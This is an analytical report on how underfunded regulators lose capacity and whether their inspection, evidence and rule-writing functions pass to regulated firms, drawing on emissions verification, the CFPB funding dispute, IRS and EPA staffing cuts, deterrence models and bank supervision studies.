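# Underfunded regulators and the transfer of their functions to regulated firms

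## What oversight bodies do, and who pays for it

An oversight body is a public regulator, inspectorate, auditor or testing institute that checks what others do. Examples include food inspectorates, pollution agencies, rail safety offices, and the institutes that the US and British governments run to test artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some can fine a company or close it down, while others can only test and report. All of them need capacity, meaning the staff, skills, equipment and access to do their work, and most of it costs money.

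A common worry about these bodies is that a government can keep one so short of money that it cannot do its work. The work then passes to private providers, sometimes to the very firms that the body was supposed to check. Critics of privatization make a looser version of this claim about public services in general. Noam Chomsky, in a passage about schools that Stephen Downes quoted on his website, said of anyone who wants to privatize and destroy something that "a standard method is first to defund it". The service stops working, people get upset, and they accept privatization. The story fits regulators less neatly. Parents notice a failing school, but few people notice an inspection that did not take place, so public anger may never arise to push the work into private hands. It therefore helps to break the claim about regulators into four links:

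1. A government or legislature withholds money from the oversight body.
2. The body can no longer do its work.
3. The work passes to private providers.
4. The checks get worse, or the transfer becomes hard to undo.

Each step can happen without leading to the next. An agency may absorb a smaller budget by dropping unneeded paperwork. It may cut inspections without any private firm stepping in, so the checks stop. If a private inspector does take over, it may be as good as the public one. The whole sequence can also happen without anyone intending it, because budgets can shrink through neglect or general austerity.

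### Four functions

In *Harnessing Private Regulation*, the legal scholar McAllister (2014) divides regulation into creating rules, monitoring whether people follow them, and correcting deviations. Other scholars she cites use finer divisions, with separate stages for setting the agenda or for adjudication. To trace who does what after a transfer, this report splits monitoring in two, because the person who collects the evidence is often not the person who judges it. An oversight body therefore has four functions: writing rules, collecting evidence, judging evidence, and enforcing.

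When the state does all the work of regulating a factory's carbon dioxide emissions, a ministry writes the rule, an inspector measures the emissions, an official compares the measurement with the rule, and an agency fines the owner if the factory has broken it. Any of these tasks can move to someone else while the state keeps the rest.

Under the European Union's emissions trading scheme, two oversight functions, collecting evidence and judging it, have moved to regulated firms and the private verifiers they hire. When McAllister (2012) described the scheme in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, it covered more than 11,000 sites in thirty European states. The operator of each site collected the evidence and wrote an annual report of the site's emissions. The operator then hired an accredited private verifier, which had access to the underlying data and judged whether the report was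 free of material misstatements. The report and the verifier's opinion went together to the national regulator. Public authorities still wrote the rules and held the power to punish.

They also told the verifier how much error to tolerate. A misstatement counted as material only if it exceeded two or five percent, depending on the type of site. If a factory reports 100,000 tonnes and the verifier finds 104,000, the report fails under the two percent threshold and passes under the five percent one. California used five percent for its own reporting programme, and the state's Air Resources Board accredited the verifiers directly. Massachusetts left part of this vetting to two outside organizations, the Climate Registry and the American National Standards Institute, which had to accredit verifiers before the state recognized them.

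Private bodies can also take over rule-writing. The United States has hundreds of private standards organizations, many of them trade associations such as the American Petroleum Institute, and a ministry could copy one of their methods for measuring emissions into its regulations. McAllister counts this as a "strong" form of reliance on private regulation because a private function replaces a public one. Enforcement seems the hardest function to hand over, and governments kept it in the third-party schemes she studied. But private actors also do some enforcement, as when environmental groups sue polluters or large companies police the environmental and labour practices of the firms they do business with.

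The four functions overlap in practice. Mendelson points out in *Supervising Outsourcing* that private bodies can make policy explicitly, through standards that agencies later adopt, or implicitly, through the way they verify compliance. A verifier who decides which gaps in the records to forgive across a hundred factories has in effect written part of the rule. A regulator that keeps only the power to fine depends on others to report violations.

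### Who can take the work over

A regulator delegates when it lets private people or firms carry out checks in its name. These inspectors vary in how independent they are of the firm they inspect.

Of the private parties that take on a regulator's work, the firm's own staff are the least independent of the firm. If a factory's engineers read the meters and the regulator relies on their readings to judge compliance, the factory is doing self-monitoring. A third-party auditor is an outside private body that checks the firm, but it is not always as independent as the name suggests. McAllister defines a third party as an external private auditor or consultant whom the regulated firm pays, and the firm often chooses the auditor as well. An industry body is more independent because no single member controls it, although the members share an interest in lenient treatment. The US Securities and Exchange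 Commission, for example, relies on self-regulatory organizations that the industry formed to look for wrongdoing on stock exchanges and to propose rules. The most independent private party is a contractor whom the state chooses and pays, such as a laboratory that analyses the inspector's samples, because the factory is not its client.

Some arrangements do not fit at a single point on this scale. In Massachusetts, a company with a contaminated site must hire a state-licensed consultant to oversee the cleanup. The consultant assigns the site to a hazard tier, approves the scope of the work, selects the remedy, and certifies that the job is complete. These consultants also perform much of the cleanup work themselves, which McAllister considers a problematic blurring of the line between regulator and regulated. They are formally outside auditors, but they are closer to a firm inspecting itself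 when they certify their own work.

Distance measures who pays for a check and who chooses it, not how skilled the checker is. Checkers closer to the firm may well be more skilled, since the factory's engineers know the plant better than any visitor. McAllister also suggests that a verifier with no power to punish may get more information from a firm than a government inspector would, because the verifier and the firm can deal with each other as peers. This argument is based on incentives rather than measured results, but it is reason enough not to assume that a check always gets worse as it moves closer to the firm.

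### Who pays for the oversight body

Oversight bodies get their money in three main ways. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants from general public funds, usually for one year. A levy is a compulsory charge that regulated firms pay to fund their oversight, whether or not the regulator does anything for a particular firm that year. A fee for service is a payment for a specific act, such as processing an application or carrying out a test.

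The Academy for Educational Development's *Fiscal Autonomy Review* (2013) lists seven common mechanisms for funding regulatory commissions. Besides appropriations, the list includes taxes on regulated companies, flat charges per company, and recurring licence fees based on sales, which all work as levies. It also includes a fee for service that a utility pays when it files a new schedule of prices.

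In 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed 57 regulators in 31 countries about their funding and staff. The OECD reported that half of the regulators relied solely on fees, 28 percent solely on the national budget, and 22 percent on both. The survey covered economic regulators in energy, electronic communications, transport and water, which can charge established companies with steady revenues, so it is weak evidence about how governments fund safety inspectorates and weaker still for AI testing institutes. The OECD's *Source of funding of regulators, by sector and country* also uses only the categories "national budget", "fees" and "both", so it does not distinguish levies from fees for service.

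A regulator's source of funds determines who can withhold them. Appropriations tend to be annual, as the OECD notes, so a legislature that wants a smaller regulator can cut its budget each year without changing its legal duties. Fees do not entirely remove this opportunity, because although about half of the fee-funded regulators set the level of the fee themselves, many of the others must propose it to a parliament, congress or executive for approval. More than a quarter of the regulators in the 2021 survey also needed the executive's permission to hire new staff, so a government could leave one of them short of inspectors without cutting its revenue. The OECD's position is that no source of funding is universally right or wrong.

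Levies and third-party audits are easy to confuse because the regulated firm pays for both. Under a levy, a factory pays the regulator, which decides whom to inspect and whom to send. Under a third-party scheme, the factory pays its own auditor and may be able to hire a different one the next year. Third-party schemes also take the cost of the audit itself off the public budget, which appeals to governments that do not want to spend more.

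### Capture, repeal, and privatization on the merits

People often describe an underfunded regulator as "captured". *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad policy that industry had no part in is not capture, and neither is industry influence that leaves the public no worse off. The paper adds that some industry participation is desirable, since it can give regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing.

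On this definition, a pollution agency that loses a third of its inspectors in a general austerity programme is underfunded but not captured. If the factories lobbied for the cut and the public suffered from it, the agency is both. Capture can also come after a transfer. Wei and colleagues include private regulators among the intermediaries through which companies can influence policy indirectly, so moving checks to private auditors may open a new channel of influence. Their findings are also a reason to use the word "capture" carefully. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI amounted to capture at that time, although many were concerned about the level of industry influence.

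Underfunding a regulator, unlike open deregulation, leaves its rules in place. Freeman and Jacobs (2021), in *Structural Deregulation*, distinguish "substantive" deregulation, which weakens or repeals rules and policies, from "structural" deregulation, which erodes an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation. A government that repeals a limit on factory emissions must usually follow a public legal procedure, opponents can challenge the decision in court, and the next government can reverse it fairly easily. A government that keeps the limit but leaves inspectors' posts empty faces far fewer of these obstacles. The US Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, exempts matters of agency management and personnel from its rulemaking requirements. The next government cannot restore an experienced staff by order, and rebuilding one takes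 time it would rather spend governing.

Freeman and Jacobs explain well why lost agency capacity is harder to see and repair than a lost rule, but their concept of structural deregulation covers only what presidents do to agencies, and legislatures can underfund agencies too. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025) applies the concept to the second Trump administration's budget and staffing moves. The practices they list, including understaffing, busywork and the sidelining of experts, weaken an agency without moving its functions to anyone else. Separate evidence is needed to show whether private providers then take over those functions, and how well they check.

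The transfer of functions from underfunded regulators is most easily confused with privatization that a government chooses on its merits. In *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, Lytton (2014) credits private certification with superior technical expertise, better inspection and greater efficiency, and considers it reliable in two cases, fire safety and kosher food. McAllister reports that by the early 1920s Underwriters Laboratory ran the largest fire-testing laboratory in the world and put its label on over 500 million products a year, and that by 1970 the Orthodox Union employed more than 750 supervisors to certify kosher food for 475 companies. If the people who understand a technology best work outside the government, it can be sensible to ask some of them to do the checking, and a regulator with a generous budget might do so too.

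But good delegation and forced delegation can both start from a shortage of resources. In both of Lytton's cases, political opposition and a lack of resources had frustrated government efforts. He writes in The Regulatory Review that private certification sometimes fills a gap where government is unwilling or unable to regulate. McAllister's case for third-party verification likewise begins with agencies that have too few inspectors. In 2006, the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States, or about 1.3 percent. She recommends more delegation, provided that agencies take on the job of "auditing the auditors".

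So a shortage followed by a transfer is not yet evidence for the claim about starved regulators. If it were, every outsourced inspection would confirm the claim and nothing could count against it. The claim requires that the regulator would have kept the work if it had had enough money. Nobody can observe that directly, but there are clues, such as whether the agency had the relevant skills before the cut and whether it kept enough staff to supervise the private inspectors afterwards. McAllister's condition is hardest to meet where delegation looks most necessary, because an agency that cannot afford its own inspectors may also be unable to afford staff to supervise private ones.

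## How budgets are held down, and when this is deliberate

The president proposes a US federal agency's budget, Congress decides how much to appropriate, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the spending, and the head of the agency decides what to ask for and whom to hire. Any of them can leave an oversight body short of money or staff, but only Congress has to do it by a public vote.

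### Cuts, vacancies, caps and frozen money

The most visible method is an outright cut. Freeman and Jacobs's *Structural Deregulation* gives an example from the Reagan years, citing a 1989 New York Times report in which regulators warned that the budget cuts of the 1980s might cost the country billions of dollars over the next decade.

Many proposed cuts never happen, so a requested cut should not be treated as money lost. In 2017, OMB proposed a budget that would have reduced the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by one-fifth in a year. Congress essentially ignored the proposal and raised the agency's funding by about 9 percent (Noll 2022, *Administrative Sabotage*). In January 2026, appropriators from both parties released spending bills for several science agencies. The administration had asked for a 57 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, but the bill gave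 the foundation $8.8 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before (FedScoop, *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*). NASA got a slight decrease instead of the requested 24 percent cut, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the administration also wanted to cut, got an increase to $1.8 billion. Most of these agencies do or fund research and don't regulate anyone, so the 2026 bills are weak evidence of how Congress would treat an unpopular regulator.

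A government can also shrink an agency by freezing hiring or leaving posts empty, even if the budget stays the same. Noll reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer law against lenders and other financial firms, lost at least 129 of its 1,600 employees during the thirteen months that Mick Mulvaney ran it, from late 2017, and that the federal workplace safety agency had only 761 inspectors in 2020, its lowest number ever. A vacancy at the top can do more damage than many vacancies lower down. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, lost its quorum in 2017, and President Trump nominated nobody to restore it for fourteen months. By Noll's account, this effectively halted the board's enforcement of the civil service laws.

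Regulators funded by fees or levies do not depend on annual appropriations, but a legislature can cap what they collect or give another body a veto over their budgets, as the Securities and Exchange Commission has over the US accounting regulator's. If the cap is in fixed dollars, inflation reduces its value every year without any further decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a similar arrangement. It draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a limit set by the 2010 law that created it.

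New duties without new money have the same effect as a budget cut, because the same staff must cover more work. In 2017 an executive order required agencies to rescind two regulations before issuing a new one. Repealing a regulation also takes staff time, since an agency must usually consult the public and be ready to defend the repeal in court. An agency that wanted one new rule could therefore have to carry out three procedures instead of one, and an executive order cannot appropriate money for the extra work.

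Finally, the executive can hold back money that Congress has granted. President Nixon did this often enough that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 to stop presidents from blocking or redirecting appropriations. The practice returned on a large scale in early 2025, when the White House froze most foreign aid. It also froze federal grants and loans until a judge intervened. Later that year, Scientific American's *White House Launches Another Assault on Science Funding* described a further effort by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to freeze billions of dollars at several agencies, including the EPA. ProPublica calls OMB under its current director, Russell Vought, a "choke point" for the money that Congress approves.

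An agency can shrink even when it spends its full appropriation. After Congress rejected the 2017 cuts to the EPA, the administration used part of the agency's money to pay staff to leave. Nearly 1,600 employees, including some of the agency's most senior scientists, had left by September 2018, even though its appropriation had grown.

### A flat budget in a growing industry

The quietest method is to leave the budget alone while the regulated industry grows. Suppose that an inspectorate's budget stays constant in cash, prices rise by 3 percent a year, and the industry doubles in size every two years. After *t* years, the inspectorate's buying power per unit of industry, as a share of what it was at the start, is

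1 / (1.03^t × 2^(t/2)).

| Years | Buying power of the budget | Size of the industry | Buying power per unit of industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 2 | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 4 | 22% |
| 6 | 84% | 8 | 10% |
| 10 | 74% | 32 | 2.3% |

If the inspectorate could visit every plant once a year at the start of the decade, and the number of plants grew with the industry, it could visit each plant only about once in 43 years by the end. Little of this decline would come from inflation, which on its own would leave the inspectorate with three-quarters of its buying power after ten years. The industry's growth on its own would leave it with about 3 percent of its original funding per plant. To keep pace with both, the budget would have to grow by about 46 percent a year.

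The example probably exaggerates the problem for most regulators. Few industries grow this fast for ten years, and the work of inspection need not grow in proportion to an industry's size. If the same few companies build larger plants, the inspectorate may need to make only a few more visits. If the work grew with the square root of the industry's size, the inspectorate would have about 13 percent of its original buying power per unit of work after ten years, which is still bad but nearly six times the figure in the table. The risk is greatest for bodies that oversee young, fast-growing technologies, such as the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which has a flat budget.

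Holding a budget flat is also the hardest method to blame on anyone, because a legislature that repeats last year's figure can truthfully say it has cut nothing, and its members may not have thought about the industry's growth.

### Two accounts of deliberate weakening

Legal scholars have mostly studied cases where the intention is easier to see. Freeman and Jacobs distinguish the erosion of an agency's capacity from the repeal of its rules, and explain why American law offers little protection against the erosion. They argue that a president who disables an agency prevents it from doing what Congress told it to do, and so encroaches on Congress's power to make law and arguably neglects his constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully. But it is unclear whether a court could remedy a breach of that duty. The statutes that protect civil servants, limit temporary appointments and forbid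 impoundment all leave room for workarounds, and courts generally treat the president as exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2021 Freeman and Jacobs concluded that only Congress could stop a president determined to weaken agencies.

Freeman and Jacobs have since softened this conclusion. In February 2025, after judges had blocked several of the new administration's moves within weeks, they wrote that they had perhaps been "too gloomy" about what existing law could do. They also warned that the damage may already be done by the time the courts act.

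A different objection comes from those who think agencies have too much power and answer to too few people. In *Constraining Bureaucracy Beyond Judicial Review*, Walker (2021) wants to "deconstruct" the regulatory state without dismantling it entirely. He points out that much of what agencies do escapes effective review by the courts. Walker was not replying to Freeman and Jacobs, but if he is right, there is more reason for elected politicians to control agencies, including through their budgets. Freeman and Jacobs could accept much of this. They do not object to smaller agencies as such, but say a president who wants them should work with Congress.

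Noll's concept of "administrative sabotage" is narrower because it covers only agencies that deliberately seek to kill or nullify all or part of a programme that Congress has charged them with administering. An agency kills a programme by depriving it of legal force, and nullifies it by leaving the law in place without any practical effect. Noll uses the US tax authority to illustrate the difference between sabotage and mere neglect. If Congress orders and pays for ten thousand audits of rich taxpayers and the authority does not carry them out, it is slacking. If it also fires everyone who knows how to do such audits, it is committing sabotage as well, because the next head of the agency cannot simply restart them.

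According to Noll, a president would want this because repeal is hard. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, had campaigned against the Affordable Care Act, and still failed to repeal it. Weakening a programme from inside the agency that runs it is politically easier and needs no vote.

Officials have defended such conduct by pointing to the president's mandate. Mulvaney told a group of bankers that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had changed under him because "elections do have consequences". Noll replies that members of Congress also win elections, and that Congress represents almost as many voters as the president does. A law must also survive many stages at which opponents can block it, whereas a president can win with the support of as little as a quarter of the electorate. He concedes that laws lag behind public opinion, and that sabotage could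 be justified in extreme cases, such as a president undermining the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850.

This reply works against presidents and agency heads but not against Congress, which is entitled to change its mind about a programme and pay less for it. A legislature that knowingly gives a regulator too little money for its duties may be acting badly, but it is not disobeying its own instructions in Noll's sense. His definition therefore leaves out underfunding by a legislature, as Freeman and Jacobs's concept does.

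Intent is also hard to prove. Officials sometimes admit what they are doing, but Noll notes that government lawyers can easily invent a technical reason for almost any reorganization or budget decision. Judges usually assess the official explanation against the agency's records and avoid asking what officials privately wanted.

### Grading the evidence for intent

An outside observer can consider more than a court usually does, but still needs a way to separate good evidence from suspicion. Sorting the evidence into three grades helps.

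The best evidence that a regulator is being underfunded deliberately is a statement by someone with power over its budget that they want to weaken it. The next best is a pattern that fits no other explanation. For example, a government might halve one regulator's budget while sparing similar agencies, although the regulator's workload is rising and nobody has offered a reason for the cut. An observer relying on such a pattern has to rule out innocent explanations, not merely find them unconvincing. A shortage with an ordinary cause, such as general austerity, a recession or a budget that nobody has revisited, is not evidence of intent, though it can do as much harm as a deliberate one.

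Russ Vought stated his aim very clearly in a private speech in 2023, a recording of which ProPublica obtained. He said he wanted the EPA's funding shut down so that it would have "no bandwidth financially" to write rules against the energy industry. According to *Russ Vought wanted feds in trauma. It's happening* (Bravender, 2025), he was running a conservative think tank when he made these remarks, which became public in October 2024. By February 2025 he was again director of OMB, the office he had led in Trump's first term, and could act on them.

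Even so, the remark does not prove that Vought caused any particular shortage at the EPA. That requires evidence of what happened to the money, such as the 2025 effort to freeze spending at the EPA and other agencies, and of how much the EPA lost as a result. His case also shows how hard it can be to distinguish deliberate cuts from general ones. According to ProPublica, in his first months back he froze vast sums of spending and dismissed tens of thousands of workers across the government. Within any one agency, cuts on that scale look like general austerity, but he had also said in the same speech that he wanted to put "bureaucrats" in general "in trauma". An observer therefore needs to know why a government is cutting everything before attributing a shortage to ordinary causes.

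Vought wanted the EPA to stop writing certain rules, but he did not propose in that passage that anyone else write or enforce them. A stated aim to weaken a regulator is good evidence for the first link in the claim about starved regulators, but it is no evidence that the person wanted to pass its work to private firms.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funding from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual appropriations, so a hostile Congress cannot cut off its funding without passing a new law. But the Bureau receives money only when its director requests it, so a hostile director can cut off the funding by not asking. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, the president can dismiss the director at will.

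Mulvaney showed how this could work in January 2018, when he requested no money for the Bureau. An agency can have an innocent reason to request nothing, such as having money in reserve, but Mulvaney had once sponsored a bill to abolish the Bureau and had told Congress that he did not like that it existed.

Russell Vought took control of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as acting director in February 2025, closed its headquarters and ordered all work to stop. Consumer groups and the employees' union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked mass firings that March. The law lets the Bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and in November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reinterpreted "earnings" to mean profits. The Federal Reserve was making a loss at the time, so under this reading the Bureau could draw nothing and would have run out of money in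 early 2026.

Kaplinsky (2026), in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong*, defends the new reading. He argues that it follows settled accounting principles, that the Bureau's past practice cannot override the limits in the statute, and that letting the Bureau draw on a central bank that was losing money would raise doubts under the Constitution's rule on appropriations. If the Bureau needs more money, he argues, it should ask Congress. This is a serious legal argument, and it could explain the cutoff without a wish to destroy the Bureau.

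Kaplinsky's reading of the word "earnings" does not explain very well why the administration adopted it when it did. Jackson rejected the theory on 30 December 2025. As Sneed (2025) reports in *Judge rebuffs Trump administration's latest attempt to shut down consumer protection watchdog*, she relied partly on Vought's prediction in October that efforts to "close down" the agency would probably succeed within two or three months. She also found that neither the statute nor the Federal Reserve's willingness to pay had changed. ABA Banking Journal's *Court rules that administration must request CFPB funding* (2026) quotes her description of the theory as a "transparent attempt to starve the CFPB of funding". Even if a higher court agreed with Kaplinsky, Vought's remarks would still be evidence of the administration's reasons for adopting his reading at that time. The Bureau therefore belongs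 in the top grade, with a stated aim. General austerity is a poor explanation, since a director who merely wanted to save money would have requested a smaller amount rather than none.

Court rulings have so far kept the Bureau running. Vought requested money after losing in court, according to WNYC Studios' *Who is Russel Vought?*. On 13 March 2026 a federal court in California also ordered the Bureau to keep requesting what it needed, according to *A Win for Consumers* (2026) by NCRC, one of the groups that brought the case. A third ruling came from Oregon on 25 September, in a suit by 22 states and the District of Columbia. It was the first to find that the refusal to request funds violated the constitutional separation of powers as well as the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects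 CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* reports that the policy of refusing to request funds had been suspended by then.

The dispute over staff has gone the same way, though less conclusively. Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, reports that in June the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the March 2025 injunction and stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the workforce. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes a more limited result, in which the court left a district judge to review a plan to lay off about half of the remaining staff. On either account, the administration could not go ahead immediately, but how many people the Bureau may dismiss remained unresolved.

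The first link in the claim holds for the Bureau, at least as a serious attempt, and the second held for a time, when Vought ordered its work to stop. The third is much more doubtful. There is little evidence that a private auditor or an industry body took over the Bureau's inspections, and an order to halt all work does not assign it to anyone else. The Bureau also kept at least part of its rule-writing role. Kaplinsky describes an ambitious agenda of proposed regulations in January 2026, on subjects such as open banking and small-business loan data, many of which the industry supported in whole or in part. State governments have some power to pursue dishonest lenders, but 22 of them went to court to get the Bureau funded, which suggests they did not see themselves as a replacement.

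Noll does mention one way hostile leadership can lead to outsourcing. An agency head who distrusts the permanent staff can give their work to more compliant contractors, and Noll cites complaints that the EPA had handed contractors dozens of critical activities, including drafting rules and reviewing public comments. But an agency head needs a budget to hire contractors, and Vought was trying to leave the Bureau without one.

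The work that the Bureau stopped doing is therefore better described as lapsed than as transferred. Banks still have compliance departments, and when no inspector comes, only those departments may be checking whether a bank treats its customers lawfully. But the Bureau has not delegated the work to them, because it has not asked them to check anything on its behalf and does not rely on what they find.

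## How a smaller budget reduces inspection

An inspectorate that loses two-fifths of its staff will usually lose more than two-fifths of its routine inspections, because some of its other work cannot be postponed. Inspectors must attend accidents, give evidence in court and complete legally required paperwork. Routine visits rarely have deadlines, so managers tend to cut them first.

Suppose an inspectorate has 50 inspectors and is responsible for 2,000 sites. Accidents, court cases and paperwork occupy 20 of them. The other 30 inspectors make 40 visits each per year, or 1,200 altogether, so if no site gets more than one visit, each has a 60 percent chance of a visit that year. The government then cuts the staff by 40 percent, to 30. Accidents, court cases and paperwork still occupy 20 inspectors, which leaves 10 to make 400 visits. The number of visits falls by two-thirds, and each site's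 chance of a visit falls to 20 percent.

More generally, if an inspectorate has *N* inspectors, *F* of them have fixed duties, and the government cuts the staff by a fraction *c*, then visits fall by the fraction

c × N / (N − F).

In the example, each 1 percent cut in staff removes about 1.7 percent of the visits. A 60 percent cut would end routine inspection, although the inspectorate would still employ 20 people.

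This result assumes that the fixed duties don't shrink. But fewer visits uncover fewer breaches, which should eventually mean fewer court cases and less paperwork. If all the duties shrank in proportion to the staff, visits would fall by only 40 percent. Most inspectorates are probably somewhere in between, since they can't control how many accidents happen but have some control over how many cases they bring.

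The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, offers a comparison because it audits tax returns much as an inspectorate visits sites. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets for Congress, reports in *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* that the IRS's appropriations fell by about 20 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2018. Its workforce fell by 22 percent, its enforcement staff by 30 percent, and the share of returns it examined by about 40 percent. The share of returns examined therefore fell by roughly twice as much as the budget, although any growth in the number of returns would partly explain why it fell further than enforcement staff.

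A more recent cut reduced audits more nearly in proportion to staff in its first year. The IRS lost about 27 percent of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and began about 30 percent fewer audits of individuals, according to a Treasury inspector general's report described in The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026). But at least one IRS division, which handles small businesses and the self-employed, did give up new checks first. It stopped opening examinations from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because it was unsure what resources it would have, according to the tax site Taxgirl (2026).

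Congress gave the EPA 18 percent less for enforcement in 2018 than in 2006, after inflation, and the agency's enforcement staff fell by 21 percent. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline* (2021), many inspectors had to spend time on extra work, such as preparing cases, that they would otherwise have spent on inspections. However, the number of cases the agency concluded tended to fall only in proportion to its staff. The agency's leaders also contributed to the decline in enforcement by choosing to concentrate on the most serious cases and, from 2017, to leave more enforcement to the states.

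### When cheating begins to pay

Fewer inspections matter more if firms behave worse as a result. The standard model of this response comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery and murder. It implies that a firm that cares only about money will comply if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds what it would save by cheating.

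Suppose that a visit has a 50 percent chance of finding a breach, the fine is £1 million, and cheating saves the firm £200,000 a year. Before the cut, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 × £1 million, or £300,000, so the firm does better by complying. After the cut, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × £1 million, or £100,000, which is less than the firm saves by cheating. The table shows the cases in between.

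| Cut in staff | Inspectors left | Free for visits | Visits per year | Chance of a visit | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 30 | 1,200 | 60% | £300,000 |
| 10% | 45 | 25 | 1,000 | 50% | £250,000 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 800 | 40% | £200,000 |
| 30% | 35 | 15 | 600 | 30% | £150,000 |
| 40% | 30 | 10 | 400 | 20% | £100,000 |

This firm has no reason to change its behaviour until the cut reaches 20 percent. A government that made a 10 percent cut and saw no increase in cheating might wrongly conclude that it could safely cut another 20 percent. In a real industry, firms would save different amounts by cheating, so compliance would probably decline gradually as cuts deepened.

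The government could try to make up for the lost visits by raising the fine, which would have to exceed £2 million to deter this firm after the 40 percent cut. Raising the fine is much cheaper than hiring inspectors, but a small firm may be unable to pay that much. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment does.

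The deterrence model assumes that firms know roughly how likely they are to be caught and act on it, which may not hold everywhere. In *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues*, CBO projected that annual spending by the IRS would rise from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $28.8 billion in 2031 and then drop to $15.0 billion the next year. It still assumed that voluntary compliance would stay largely stable throughout. CBO did not measure this stability, but the assumption is reasonable for taxpayers whose income other parties report to the IRS, since they have little opportunity to cheat however few auditors there are. The model should work better where only an inspector can discover the breach.

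### Evidence that firms respond

Measuring how firms respond to a weaker regulator is hard because misconduct also affects the regulator's budget. If a government hires more inspectors whenever fraud increases, the data may seem to show that inspectors cause fraud. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) avoids this problem by studying a supervisor that lost its staff for a reason unrelated to the firms it supervised.

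Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised American savings institutions, which took deposits and mostly lent money for homes. Each regional bank belonged to its member institutions, but its president acted as supervisory agent for a federal board in Washington. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had sought the move since the 1950s, and the official reason was better transport. According to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft, also the source of the figures below, 37 of the 48 supervision employees resigned rather than relocate. Only two of those who stayed were field agents, and they divided almost 500 institutions between them. Later in the decade, three institutions per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

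Federal examiners, who checked the accounts but could not order changes, did not leave in such numbers, but examinations in the district still fell by 28 percent. Most of the remaining examinations took part of a day instead of several days. Recruitment was slow, partly because the Office of Management and Budget ordered staff reductions at the end of 1983. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

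Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered institutions in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. The same federal rules applied to both groups. The institutions that had lost their supervisors put more of their assets into commercial property, construction loans and similar ventures, which were riskier than home loans. By the end of 1985, the share of these investments was about 7 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The institutions' total assets also grew 15 to 21 percent faster.

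Falling oil prices do not seem to explain the increase, although Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil. The increase also appeared in Arkansas, which produced little oil, when the economists compared the state with neighbouring Missouri. Commercial banks in the same district, which had the same local economy but a different supervisor, showed no such change. The most persuasive evidence is that the build-up of risky investments stopped when supervision returned in early 1986, as the other eleven districts lent 250 staff for an intensive six-week round of inspections.

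Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lack of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the federal deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others. It combines the extra risks that the institutions took with the rate at which similar risks led to failure in other districts. Kandrac and Schlusche describe the calculation as naive.

The case does not fit Becker's model perfectly. Much of the extra lending was legal, because Congress had recently allowed savings institutions to make such loans. The missing supervisors had therefore been restraining dangerous conduct as well as catching breaches. The loss of staff was also far more severe than most budget cuts, but there is some evidence that smaller differences in supervision matter too. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, compares banks that get more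 supervisory attention because they are among the largest in their region with similar banks elsewhere. The closely supervised banks held loans that were less risky, and they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

*Public Enforcement of Securities Market Rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) examines budgets and enforcement records from 1946 to 2010 at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. It uses a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which past values of the budget and of enforcement help to predict both. An unexpected budget increase of typical size (one standard deviation) was followed by an 11 percent fall in injunctions within five years and a 14 percent fall within ten. Injunctions are court orders that the SEC obtains mainly to stop ongoing violations. Lohse and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of better compliance.

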